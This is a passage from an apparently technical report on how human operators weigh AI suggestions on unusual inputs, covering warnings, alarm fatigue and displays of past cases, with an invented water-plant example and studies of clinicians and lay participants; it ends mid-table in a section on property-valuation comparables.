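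In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) gave online participants an AI's predictions to adjust. Some participants saw only ordinary inputs, some only far ones, and some both. The ideal adjustment was larger for far inputs, but participants who saw both kinds did not vary their adjustments enough, a habit the paper calls *naïve adjusting*. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those of participants who saw only one kind. The difficulty of far inputs can't explain this gap, because participants who saw only far inputs did much better. Those who saw both kinds had trouble telling them apart or acting on the difference.

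*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), by three of the four researchers, describes a similar habit in situations where the person knows something the AI does not. People average their own prediction with the AI's and give the AI the same weight every time, whether or not they have useful knowledge of their own. One of the three, Balakrishnan, reports in *The Indispensable Human in the Age of AI* that this raised prediction errors by 20% to 61%. Balakrishnan gives the example of a fashion manager who has noticed a social media trend that the company's forecasting software has no data on. The manager should depart from the forecast much further for that product than for the others.

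Earlier studies gave conflicting answers to the simpler question of whether people follow an AI more or less on inputs far from past cases. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more on such inputs, even though it was less accurate there. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, call this result surprising. Of the conflicting results, it is the worst for anyone hoping that operators will catch a system's mistakes unaided.

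*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, also from 2021, found both patterns across three tasks. In two of them, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, with a different set of records for each task. A far input could be a young defendant when the AI had learned only from older ones. In both tasks, participants agreed with the AI less often on far inputs and accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. In the third task, they identified people's professions from short biographies and agreed with the AI more often on far inputs than on ordinary ones.

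*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

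| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The mammograms were not necessarily unusual, so the study did not test far inputs. But the wrong suggestions came after a run of good ones, as far inputs often do. An operator at the invented plant may have seen KEEP turn out well for months before the river reaches 90 NTU.

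The software may give no sign that a case is unusual. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, a radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know." Other physicians in the study worried that a system that always gives an answer can create an impression of certainty.

### What warnings and endorsements changed

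DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues next tested a *warning*, which told participants when an input's feature values lay outside the AI's training data, and an *endorsement*, which told them when the values were typical. The table shows how much each message reduced the average deviation from the best possible prediction.

| Message | Reduction in deviation |
|---|---|
| Warning on far inputs | 35% |
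| Endorsement on ordinary inputs | 28% |
| Both | 49% |

Participants did better with both the warning and the endorsement than with the warning alone. If a system warns about every far input, an operator can in principle infer that any input without a warning is ordinary, so the endorsement adds no information. But people apparently don't reliably draw conclusions from a missing warning. They may also need a reminder to leave good predictions alone, since a participant who adds too much to an ordinary prediction makes it worse.

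The messages probably removed only part of the problem. If people without messages in this second experiment deviated 2.4 to 2.8 times as much as people who see only one kind of input, as in the first experiment, a 49% reduction would still leave people with messages deviating about 24% to 41% more than people who see only one kind of input. This estimate is rough because it combines two experiments.

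A third experiment added inputs with features only just outside the range of the training data, which the researchers call *fringeliers*, and the messages remained effective. Fringeliers matter in practice because a simple range check gives the same result for a slight excess as for an extreme one. At the invented plant, where past turbidity never exceeded 40 NTU, readings of 41 and 90 would both be out of range. A system that works well at 40 will probably still work at 41, so an operator who reacts equally strongly to both readings will often reject a good suggestion. A warning that shows how far a reading is out of range lets the operator treat the two differently.

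These experiments don't show how well warnings would work on the job. The participants were not professionals, and the warnings were accurate, appearing when the feature values really were unusual. The researchers also knew the best possible prediction and could measure how far each participant's prediction was from it. At a real plant in its first great flood, nobody knows the right adjustment, and a warning can show that the operator should rely less on the suggestion without showing what to do instead.

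An endorsement might also lead operators to put in less effort. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people who checked facts with an AI's help put in less effort when the AI was confident. A typical input can still come with a wrong suggestion. In the previous section's example, 495 of the system's 595 errors were on ordinary inputs, so even with a perfect detector of far inputs, the operator would see an endorsement beside those 495 wrong suggestions. The wording should therefore claim only that the input resembles past cases, not that the suggestion is reliable.

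### Why the studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because the researchers measured different things. The 2021 studies measured whether people followed the AI more or less on far inputs, while DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues compared people's adjustments with the ideal ones. People can adjust in the right direction but by too little. The participants who predicted reoffending agreed with the AI less often on far inputs, which is better than ignoring the difference, but they may still have agreed with it too often.

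The task also matters, because people need some basis for rejecting a suggestion. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* suggests that people have more intuitions about professions than about reoffending. Those intuitions led participants to overrule the AI on ordinary biographies, which partly explains why they did worse on them than the AI alone. This does not explain why they agreed with the AI more on unusual biographies. Perhaps those biographies gave them less basis for judging the answer themselves, and people with no idea of the answer may follow even a weak suggestion.

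The same reasoning could explain Chiang and Yin's result, and it implies that a warning will help some operators much more than others. At the invented plant, the operator who worked through an earlier flood can take the warning as a reason to trust memory over the AI's suggestion. The recruit learns only that KEEP has little support, and needs something else to go on, such as a laboratory test or a colleague to call.

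Another difference is whether people get feedback. They can learn where a system fails if they soon find out whether each suggestion was right. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that without that information, people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. This works fairly well on inputs the person understands, but when an input is unfamiliar to both the person and the model, agreement may mean only that both have made the same mistake.

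Operators also have few chances to learn from far inputs. Suppose an operator reviews 20 suggestions a day and one input in a hundred is far. They would see about one far input a week, usually of a different kind each time, and might never find out what the right action was. Participants in an experiment can see many far inputs within an hour and may learn to recognise them faster than an operator would, so it is uncertain whether operators' unaided performance would be better or worse than the experiments suggest.

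### General warnings and training

A system that cannot tell when an input is far from past cases could still remind its operators that it makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such reminders in three experiments. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples containing dark and light cells and judged whether each patient had a fictitious disease. They classified 60 samples with suggestions from an AI that made systematic errors, then another 25 without the AI.

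In the first experiment, the researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. A third group got no figure. Each group had 52 to 64 members. The two figures are equivalent, but the error figure did more to stop people from following incorrect suggestions, and from repeating the AI's errors after they had stopped using it. The evidence on such wording is mixed. Vicente and Matute cite studies by Kim and Song in which either figure made people less willing to accept the AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

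The second experiment, with 198 people, replaced the figures with a general message about errors and biases in AI, and participants again copied fewer of the AI's errors. The third, with 243 people, added a group that received the message but no AI suggestions. The message gave some protection to those who did get suggestions, but they still made more errors than the people who worked without AI.

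A general warning gives people a reason to doubt every suggestion equally, but they need to doubt some much more than others. In Vicente and Matute's task, people could compensate by looking harder at the picture because the rule for classifying the samples was clear. An operator often has no such rule when the input is far from any past case.

Training might teach people to make the distinction themselves. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied lessons about machine learning for this purpose. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried more practical training with 234 people who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. An AI classified each review and highlighted the ten words that had most influenced the result.

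Some participants trained by "debugging" the AI's advice on eight reviews. They marked whether the verdict was right, corrected any highlights that seemed wrong, and then saw the correct answers. The researchers chose the eight so that half the verdicts were wrong and half the highlights were unhelpful, in every combination. They hoped participants would learn to judge each piece of advice on its merits.

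The trained participants relied on the AI less without becoming any better at choosing when to rely on it. They also underestimated its accuracy. He and colleagues think that seeing the AI fail early in the practice may have caused this, and that participants' inflated view of their own ability may have made it worse. The design of the practice probably contributed too, because the AI was right on 50% of the practice reviews but on 80% of those in the main task. The researchers had deliberately kept practice accuracy low to encourage a critical attitude and avoid revealing the AI's real accuracy.

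When participants in Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's study gave the AI's predictions too little weight, the main cause was overconfidence in their own judgement, more than distrust of the AI. Training that only lowers an operator's opinion of the system will not correct that overconfidence. Practice on a realistic mixture of ordinary and far inputs, with the far ones labelled, would be more useful because operators could see where the system's accuracy drops and where it doesn't. They should also practise on the same kinds of inputs without the system, to find out how often their own judgement is right.

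Balakrishnan describes a simpler remedy for a related problem, where people have information the AI lacks. Telling people which features the AI uses reduced their prediction errors by 25%. Instructing them to start from the AI's prediction and adjust it only for what they alone knew reduced the remaining errors by 21%, for a total reduction of about 41%. At the invented plant, an operator who knows that the system uses only turbidity and temperature can tell that its prediction does not account for a solvent spill upstream. The instruction to start from the AI's prediction is riskier for inputs far from any past case, because the prediction may be a poor starting point.

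### What happens after many false warnings

When far inputs are rare, most flags can be false alarms, as calculated in the previous section. An operator who checks warning after warning and finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking, and will then miss the one that matters. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* illustrates this problem, called *alarm fatigue*, with an imagined nurse in an understaffed surgical wing where alarms have been going off all night.

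The evidence from real workplaces is suggestive but thin. Lai and colleagues installed a model on a Reddit forum to report comments it predicted were toxic, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because so many of its reports were wrong. This is one anecdote, and the model flagged toxic comments rather than cases unlike past ones, but it shows that people may abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that some clinicians dismissed alerts and that trust could collapse after a system made errors, even when its overall performance was within the expected range. Ten of the studies reported the opposite problem, such as clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations, so developers cannot assume that professionals will err only by being too cautious.

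None of this gives the rate of false warnings at which operators stop paying attention. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues' experiments can't provide it either, because their warnings were accurate. Their 35% improvement is best read as what a warning can achieve while people still believe it. A test lasting weeks, with realistic false alarms, would be more informative about a real control room.

A lower p-value threshold can prevent some false warnings without better detection. Suppose the invented plant takes a reading every minute and flags those with a conformal p-value of 0.05 or less. On a day when nothing unusual happens, it will raise about 72 flags on average. At ten minutes per flag, an operator would need 12 hours to check them all. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 would cut the average to about seven, but the system would miss some of the milder far inputs.

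Grouping warnings that share a cause also helps. A six-hour flood produces 360 readings, but the system can show one warning when the flood begins and repeat it only if the turbidity rises much further or a second feature becomes unusual. The system can also save its most intrusive warnings, such as a sound or a message that the operator has to acknowledge, for inputs where the suggested action could do serious harm. If the plant's intake is already closed for maintenance, an unusual reading might need only a note on the screen, because the operator can't keep river water in use anyway.

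When a system shows fewer warnings, operators may take a blank space on the screen as a sign that all is well. If the system cannot calculate the distance to the nearest past case, perhaps because a sensor has failed, it should show that the calculation failed instead of leaving the space blank.

### What to put in the warning

"Unusual input: use caution" gives an operator little to act on. It also has the weakness of a general warning, since it doesn't help the operator decide what to doubt. A useful warning names the unusual feature, gives the size of the difference and explains what this means for the suggestion. At the invented plant it could read:

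> Turbidity is 90 NTU. The highest in our records is 40 NTU. The system suggests KEEP because an operator kept the intake open at 40 NTU. That case does not show whether the plant can treat water this cloudy. The system uses only turbidity and temperature.

The first two sentences are those suggested in the previous section. The next two connect the difference to the suggestion, which participants in the experiments often did not do fully on their own. The last applies Balakrishnan's finding about naming the features, and may prompt the operator to consider what else is happening on the river. Nobody has tested this exact message, so the plant would have to test it with its own operators.

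How the unusual feature affects the suggestion depends on the decision. For a suggested coagulant dose, the warning could add that the dose is probably too low, but only if engineers have evidence for this, such as results from laboratory trials. Without that evidence, the claim could lead the operator to make a large adjustment in the wrong direction. The warning can instead recommend testing the water before anyone relies on the suggested dose.

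A record of past performance, such as "The suggestion was wrong in 6 of the last 20 cases like this", is useful if those cases were similar to the current one. Vicente and Matute's first experiment gives some reason to count the errors rather than the successes. The plant has no similar cases at 90 NTU. Twenty earlier warnings at 41 to 45 NTU would reveal little about a flood twice as cloudy, so the warning to the operator should leave out the error count.

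## Choosing which past cases to show

An operator who reads the plant's warning may well want to see the past cases behind the suggestion. Showing past cases helped people catch a system's errors in some experiments but made wrong suggestions more convincing in others. The effect depended largely on which cases the researchers picked and what they showed alongside those cases.

### Four ways to choose

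The obvious choice is to show the nearest cases. A system can search for these among all its records, or only among records with the action it has just suggested. If it searches only records with that action, every case the operator sees will support the suggestion, even if the suggestion is wrong.

A system can instead show *typical cases* of the suggested action, which need not resemble the input. It can show *boundary cases*, which lie close to where the recorded action changes. Or it can show *error cases*, where its suggestion would have been wrong. To find error cases, engineers hide one record at a time, let the system suggest an action from the rest, and compare the suggestion with the recorded action.

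Here is what each choice offers at the invented water plant, where the river is at 90 NTU and 4 °C:

| Choice | Case (invented) | What the operator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest | A (40 NTU, 6 °C, KEEP), then B and C | Even the best match had water 50 NTU clearer |
| Typical of KEEP | An ordinary day at 12 NTU and 10 °C | Operators usually keep the intake open when the water is clear |
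| Boundary | B (38 NTU, 9 °C, KEEP) and E (30 NTU, 18 °C, SWITCH) | One operator switched on a warm day |
| Error | E | With E hidden, B is the closest case left, so the system wrongly suggests KEEP |

None of these cases contains evidence about water at 90 NTU, and some could mislead. The boundary cases might convince the operator that temperature determines whether to switch, because the only SWITCH case among them comes from a warm day. The error case gives a reason to doubt the system, but that reason is unrelated to floods. The nearest cases are the most informative of the four if the operator can see how distant they are, but otherwise they are probably the most misleading.

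### Why agreement among distant cases is weak evidence

Operators kept the intake open in cases A, B and C, but for judging today's flood, these cases are close to one confirmation of KEEP rather than three. No two of them are more than 0.85 apart on the plant's scale, while today's input is at least 5.02 from each.

The water was also clearer in all of these cases than in the input. Suppose the plant cannot treat river water above a certain turbidity. If KEEP worked at 35, 38 and 40 NTU, that limit is above 40, but it could be 45 or 200. A hundred more successful days in the same range would make the operator more confident about using KEEP at 40 NTU but not at 90.

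If KEEP had worked at 80 NTU and at 100 NTU in equally cold water, those two cases would support the suggestion at 90 NTU much better than any number of cases at 40 NTU. For KEEP to fail at 90, the plant would have to stop coping as the water got cloudier, then cope again when it got cloudier still.

Software can check for both problems. The out-of-range check described earlier finds features on which every candidate case lies on the same side of the input. The system can also compare the candidates' distances from one another with their distances from the input. At the plant, the closest candidate is about six times as far from the input as the two farthest-apart candidates are from each other. In that situation, the display should use a more accurate summary, such as "All three past cases are much alike, and all had much clearer water", instead of presenting "3 of 3 cases: KEEP" as a vote.

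### Near cases or typical ones?

Operators also need to judge whether a past case resembles the input, which takes knowledge of the subject. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested how much this knowledge matters. They showed 96 English speakers a neural network's classifications of handwritten digits, some in familiar Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, an Indian script. The network had misclassified 9 of the 21 digits in each script. Participants saw each classification with the three nearest training images and rated how correct it was from 1 to 5.

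| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of right readings | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average rating of wrong readings | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Wrong readings that participants identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |

The percentages leave out neutral ratings. Participants spent about 15 seconds on a wrong reading in either script, so haste does not explain why they missed more errors in Kannada. They also rated the examples beside wrong Kannada readings as fairly helpful, with an average of 3.71 out of 5.

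Everyone in this experiment saw examples, so it cannot show whether the examples helped. Ford and Keane describe an earlier study by Kenny and colleagues in which some people saw no examples. In that study, which used familiar numerals, the examples made wrong readings seem less wrong, although people still recognised them as errors.

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, then tried typical examples instead. Their method first finds the parts of the image that matter most to the network for each digit. It also builds a prototype of the digit by giving every pixel its median value across the training images. It then ranks the training images of the suggested digit by how closely they match the prototype in the important parts, and shows the best three. Because the ranking compares each image with the prototype and not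 with the input, the input affects the choice mainly through the digit the network assigned to it.

In the experiment, 98 people who did not know the script judged 36 readings, half of them wrong. One group saw nearest examples and the other saw typical ones. The researchers also measured the distances for a separate sample of 100 test images.

| | Nearest examples | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|
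| Average distance from the input | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Average distance from the prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Rating of wrong readings (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right readings (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Readings judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Readings judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
| Time per reading | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The examples further from the input worked better, likely because when a network misreads an oddly shaped digit, the nearest images of the suggested digit are oddly shaped too, so they match the input well. A typical image shows what the suggested digit should look like, which makes the mismatch easier to see. The two groups gave similar ratings for helpfulness, trust and satisfaction, so a survey alone would not have revealed which examples worked better.

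The improvement is modest, and again nobody worked without examples, so we can't tell whether typical examples are better than none. The digits were clean and centred, and the researchers chose ones that the network often confuses, rather than inputs far from its training data.

Typical examples have a more basic problem with far inputs, which may look unlike the typical cases of every action. In the experiment, every image showed one of a few known digits, so an image that looked unlike a typical 4 was probably another digit. The flood at the invented plant resembles neither an ordinary KEEP day nor the day in case E. An operator who rejected suggestions whenever the typical case looked different would reject all of them during a flood, including the right ones.

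### Past cases compared with feature scores

The main alternative to showing past cases is a *feature-based explanation*, which scores or highlights each feature by how much it contributed to the suggestion. At the plant, it might show that turbidity contributed more than temperature, but it would not show that the turbidity was far outside the recorded range.

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues compared the two kinds of explanation by asking 26 people to think aloud as they worked. Half of them judged from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant first answered alone, then saw the same questions again with an AI's suggestions. For half of the questions, the suggestion came with a feature-based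 explanation. For the rest, it came with the two nearest past cases, each with the AI's prediction and the correct answer.

The recordings revealed three ways in which people came to override a suggestion:

- They had a strong opinion about the answer. One participant knew that some truck drivers earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction for one of them.
- They knew enough about the features to find fault with the explanation. One thought that a past case was a poor match because, at that person's age, the difference between two kinds of degree mattered.
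- They saw a sign that the AI was unreliable, most often that it had been wrong about both of the similar past cases.

Past cases led to better decisions than feature scores did in both tasks:

| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| People with feature scores | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| People with past cases | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Feature scores made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Several participants scanned the highlighted words in a biography instead of reading it. With past cases, people accepted more of the AI's correct suggestions, and when the AI was wrong, they were about as accurate as they had been alone. The sample was small, and Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. Participants also thought aloud, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

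Their published counts can also be used to calculate how much the AI's record on the two past cases mattered. The table covers all 208 decisions participants made with past cases.

| AI's predictions on the two past cases | Decisions | AI's suggestion was wrong | Participant overrode it and was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 23 | 20 |
| One wrong | 59 | 22 | 5 |
| Both right | 126 | 33 | 9 |

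Participants avoided 87% of the wrong suggestions when the AI had failed on both past cases, but only about a quarter of the other wrong suggestions. So the past cases helped participants catch errors mainly when the cases came with evidence of the AI's failures.

This is a problem for inputs far from any past case. If engineers at the invented plant hide A, B and C in turn, the system suggests KEEP each time, as the operator did. The display would then show three correct suggestions out of three, the pattern that raised the least suspicion, although all three cases come from water at 40 NTU or clearer.

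People who know little about a task have the most to gain from a record of the AI's failures, because the other two ways of overriding a suggestion require knowledge of the task. The five participants who did worst alone improved from an average of 43.8% to 52.5% with past cases.

Doctors in a small study also rejected wrong suggestions more often when shown past cases than when shown highlights. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) describes the study, in which eleven physicians and three medical students classified single heartbeats from electrocardiograms. One display overlaid the traces of the 50 most similar past heartbeats and showed how many had each diagnosis. Another highlighted the parts of the trace that mattered most to the model. When the model was wrong, participants agreed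 with it 48% of the time with similar heartbeats and 73% with highlights. When it was right, they agreed 70% of the time with similar heartbeats and 64% with highlights. These figures are rough because each participant saw only four wrong predictions per display.

The recordings help to explain the difference. With highlights, seven of the 14 participants leaned towards the right answer and then talked themselves into the model's wrong one. Similar heartbeats gave participants evidence they could use to challenge the model. In one example, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant noticed that the abnormal ones looked more like the patient's heartbeat because they too lacked a P-wave, a small bump before the main spike. The participant overruled the model and was right. They could do this because the display drew its neighbours from every diagnosis, not only the one the model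 suggested.

### When examples persuade

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 people judged whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some also saw the three nearest training images with that label. Adding these images to the label and confidence raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.1% for everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, but lowered it from 61.7% to 57.2% for dog breeds.

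People could use the nearest images when they could see the difference between the right label and the suggested one. In one photograph the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, and pictures of real lorikeets showed a blue and orange pattern that the bird did not have. But when it confused a Gordon setter with a Bernese mountain dog, most people could not tell the breeds apart, so pictures of the wrong breed seemed to confirm the network's label.

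These averages come from an unusual mixture of images. The network was wrong about two-thirds of them, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than either group scored on dogs. The harm came from the altered images. On natural dog photographs, with each kind weighted by how often it occurs, people shown the nearest images scored 82.9%, better than people shown any other display. An automatic rule based on the network's confidence scored 81.1%.

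Before each question, all participants, including those who then saw only the confidence score, saw three correctly labelled images of the suggested category. The experiment therefore measured the effect of showing nearest cases to people who had already seen ordinary examples.

A follow-up study did not find the same benefit on ImageNet. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen found that people shown the nearest images scored 75.8%, while people shown no explanation scored 81.6%. The two groups saw different images and suggestions from different classifiers, so the explanations may not account for the whole gap.

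The follow-up also used photographs of birds and tried a third display, which matched small patches of the input with patches of past images and drew boxes around the matches. The table shows how people did with three of the displays.

| Display | Wrong bird labels rejected | Right bird labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 41.2% | 89.9% | 65.5% |
| Nearest images | 33.2% | 96.3% | 64.8% |
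| Images with matched patches | 53.5% | 86.0% | 69.7% |

Seeing plain neighbours made people more likely to accept the AI's label, which helped when the label was right and hurt when it was wrong. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the patch method did better because it picked more varied images, with more evidence against a wrong label. But people who saw the same images without the boxes scored only 65.7%, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the boxes.

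The patch display also made people reject more of the right labels. Compared with no explanation, it raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points on wrong labels and lowered it by 3.9 on right ones. Half of the labels in the experiment were wrong, which favours a display that makes people sceptical. At those rates, the display increases correct decisions only if more than about 24% of suggestions are wrong. The classifier was wrong on about 17% of ordinary test images, so showing the display every time would have slightly reduced the number of correct decisions. A system could reserve such a display for far inputs if its records show that it errs more often on them.

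*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that examples can persuade. In the study, 274 participants identified the bird in each of 12 photographs, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI's suggestion was right for seven of the photographs. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw highlighted features, the two nearest past images, or both. The past images had no labels because the researchers wanted them to carry about the same information as the highlights.

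| Shown with the suggestion | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer despite a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Past images | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

No explanation improved on showing the suggestion alone. People who saw past images accepted more correct suggestions than people who saw only highlights, but they also gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw only the suggestion. The images did not make wrong suggestions easier to resist, though they did make the AI's suggestion easier to predict. In a second task, participants had to guess the suggestion from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both past images showed the species it had suggested, they guessed much better from images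 than from highlights.

Expertise may not protect people from this. Casolin and colleagues cite an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which bird experts were more easily misled than novices when good examples accompanied a wrong suggestion. They also cite a clinical study by Du and colleagues that found no significant difference between examples and feature scores in how often people accepted recommendations. The advantage Suresh and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the display they used.

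The missing labels probably explain part of the contrast with Chen and colleagues, whose participants could see the correct answer for each past case and whether the AI had got it right. Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for an earlier study by Wang and Yin, in which examples did not help people rely on the AI appropriately. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the model got right, which left out the most useful warning sign, the model's past mistakes. These experiments differ in many other ways, and none varied the labels alone, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

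### What to put beside each case

The evidence favours choosing past cases without regard to the suggested action. If the system searches only KEEP records, the operator will see only KEEP cases, and the display should include a notice that the search excluded other records. A separate search can find the closest case in which someone took a different action.

Each case should also include the outcome of the action, because the action alone shows only what an earlier operator decided. At the invented plant, the log for case A might show that the treated water met the standard but the filters came close to their limit. That would be a strong reason to doubt KEEP at 90 NTU, and a count of KEEP cases could not reveal it.

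The display should then show whether the system was right about each case. Engineers have to exclude each case from the system's records before testing the system on it. Otherwise, a system that copies the nearest record will find the case itself and get it right every time. Where the outcome is known, the system's answer should be judged against that outcome rather than the earlier operator's decision, which may have been a mistake.

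No study described here showed people the distance of each past case. Suresh and colleagues considered it for their heartbeat display but decided that the raw number would mean nothing to doctors, so they showed only the order of similarity. An order looks the same whether the cases are close or far. When the neighbours looked wrong, it did not occur to the participants that the data might contain too few heartbeats of that kind. For the flood, the display could give differences in familiar units instead:

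> No past case is close to today's reading. The nearest one is at least six times as far away as the nearest case is for 95% of ordinary readings.

| Past case (invented) | Compared with today | Action | Outcome | System's suggestion with this case hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 NTU clearer, 2 °C warmer | KEEP | Met the standard; filters near their limit | KEEP |
| B | 52 NTU clearer, 5 °C warmer | KEEP | Met the standard | KEEP |
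| C | 55 NTU clearer, 1 °C warmer | KEEP | Met the standard | KEEP |

Engineers can use the held-out ordinary readings to set the limit for what counts as close. If 95% of those readings at the invented plant are within 0.8 of their nearest past case, then case A's distance of 5.02 is more than six times that limit.

The statement belongs above the cases, so that the operator reads it before seeing three rows all marked KEEP. Nobody has tested such a display, so we don't know whether it would stop the cases from persuading people. Encouragingly, when the researchers in the heartbeat study explained to the doctors after the sessions that poor neighbours can result from a shortage of similar data, the doctors understood.

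## Accounting for the differences between a past case and the present one

The operator of the invented water plant can see that the water in case A was 50 NTU clearer than today's. To use the case, the operator also has to know whether that difference makes KEEP the wrong action, or how much more coagulant the water needs because of it. Property valuers face this problem with almost every house and have a standard method for it.

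### How valuers adjust a past sale

A valuer finds recent sales of similar houses, called *comparables*, and estimates what each would have sold for if it had matched the house in question, the *subject*. The valuer lowers a comparable's price for each respect in which it is better than the subject and raises it for each respect in which it is worse. The valuer then combines the adjusted prices into one estimate.

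Cheetham and Bonissone (2001), in *Method for estimating the value of real property*, automated this for General Electric with a database of rules. In their example, a comparable property sold for $175,000. It was 200 square feet smaller than the property being valued, which adds $5,450, and its plot was 5,000 square feet larger, which subtracts $5,000. It also had no pool, which adds $10,000. Four smaller differences add another $10,300, so the adjusted price is $195,750.

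The *net* adjustment here is $20,750, or 12% of the sale price. The *gross* adjustment, which ignores the signs, is $30,750, or 18%. Valuers look at both because large adjustments in opposite directions can cancel out in the net figure, making a poor match look good.

Researchers in *case-based reasoning*, a branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing old solutions, call this step adaptation. *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* (López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues) describes a cycle in which a system retrieves a similar case, reuses its solution with any necessary changes, revises the result after a test or an expert's review, and retains it as a new case. *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition* (d'Aquin, Badra and colleagues) points out that adaptation is hard to automate because it depends on knowledge of the subject matter. For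 example, someone at General Electric had to decide that a pool was worth $10,000.

The nearest case isn't always the easiest to adapt. Smyth and Keane (1994), in *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design*, argued that the best case is the one that needs the least adaptation. Suppose the plant had two more records, one at 65 NTU and 4 °C and the other at 85 NTU and 17 °C. The first is slightly nearer to today's input on the plant's scale (a distance of 2.50 against 2.65). But using it requires knowing the effect of an extra 25 NTU in a flood, which the plant has hardly any data on. Using the second mainly requires knowing the effect of temperature, which the ordinary records cover much better.

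A system can also learn adjustments by comparing its own records in pairs. *Applying the Case Difference Heuristic to Learn Adaptations from Deep Network Features* (2021) describes neural networks that learn how the difference between two problems relates to the difference between their solutions. In early tests on unfamiliar inputs with many features, a system that adapted cases this way could outperform a network that predicted the answer directly. *Inverting Non-Injective Functions with Twin Neural Network Regression* (2026) notes that pairing can also square the number of training examples, which helps when the data set is small. But pairing cannot widen the range of the data. No two of the plant's records differ by more than 35 NTU, so no pair shows the effect of a 50 NTU difference.

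### Changing one feature at a time

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes the adjustments from an AI model instead of a list of rules. The simple method, *linear adjustment*, measures how fast the model's prediction changes with each feature near the comparable, then multiplies each rate by the difference in that feature between the comparable and the subject. This is inaccurate when the rate changes between the two, as it would if the first extra 100 square feet added more to a small house's value than the next 100.

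Their alternative, *trace adjustment*, goes from the comparable to the subject in steps, ideally changing one feature at each step. Every step before the last ends at a hypothetical house, partly like the comparable and partly like the subject. The price follows a straight line within each step, but the slope can differ between steps, so the joined lines can approximate a curve. Mathematicians call this a piecewise-linear function. The software finds the steps by minimising a weighted sum of five penalties:

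- **Faithfulness:** the gap between the trace and the model's own predictions.
- **Sparsity:** the amount by which features change between steps.
- **Disjointness:** changing the same feature more than once.
- **Monotonicity:** reversals, such as a price that rises and then falls.
- **Evenness:** price changes of very different sizes.

The last four are meant to make the trace easier to read, but they trade off against the first. On house prices, giving any of them more weight made the trace follow the model less closely.

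### Why the estimate and the model can disagree

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a house of 910 square feet and two larger comparables.

| | First comparable | Second comparable |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sale price | $600,000 | $710,000 |
| Living area | −$76,800 | −$98,700 |
| Condition | +$2,800 | 0 |
| Distance to downtown | +$44,800 | +$47,900 |
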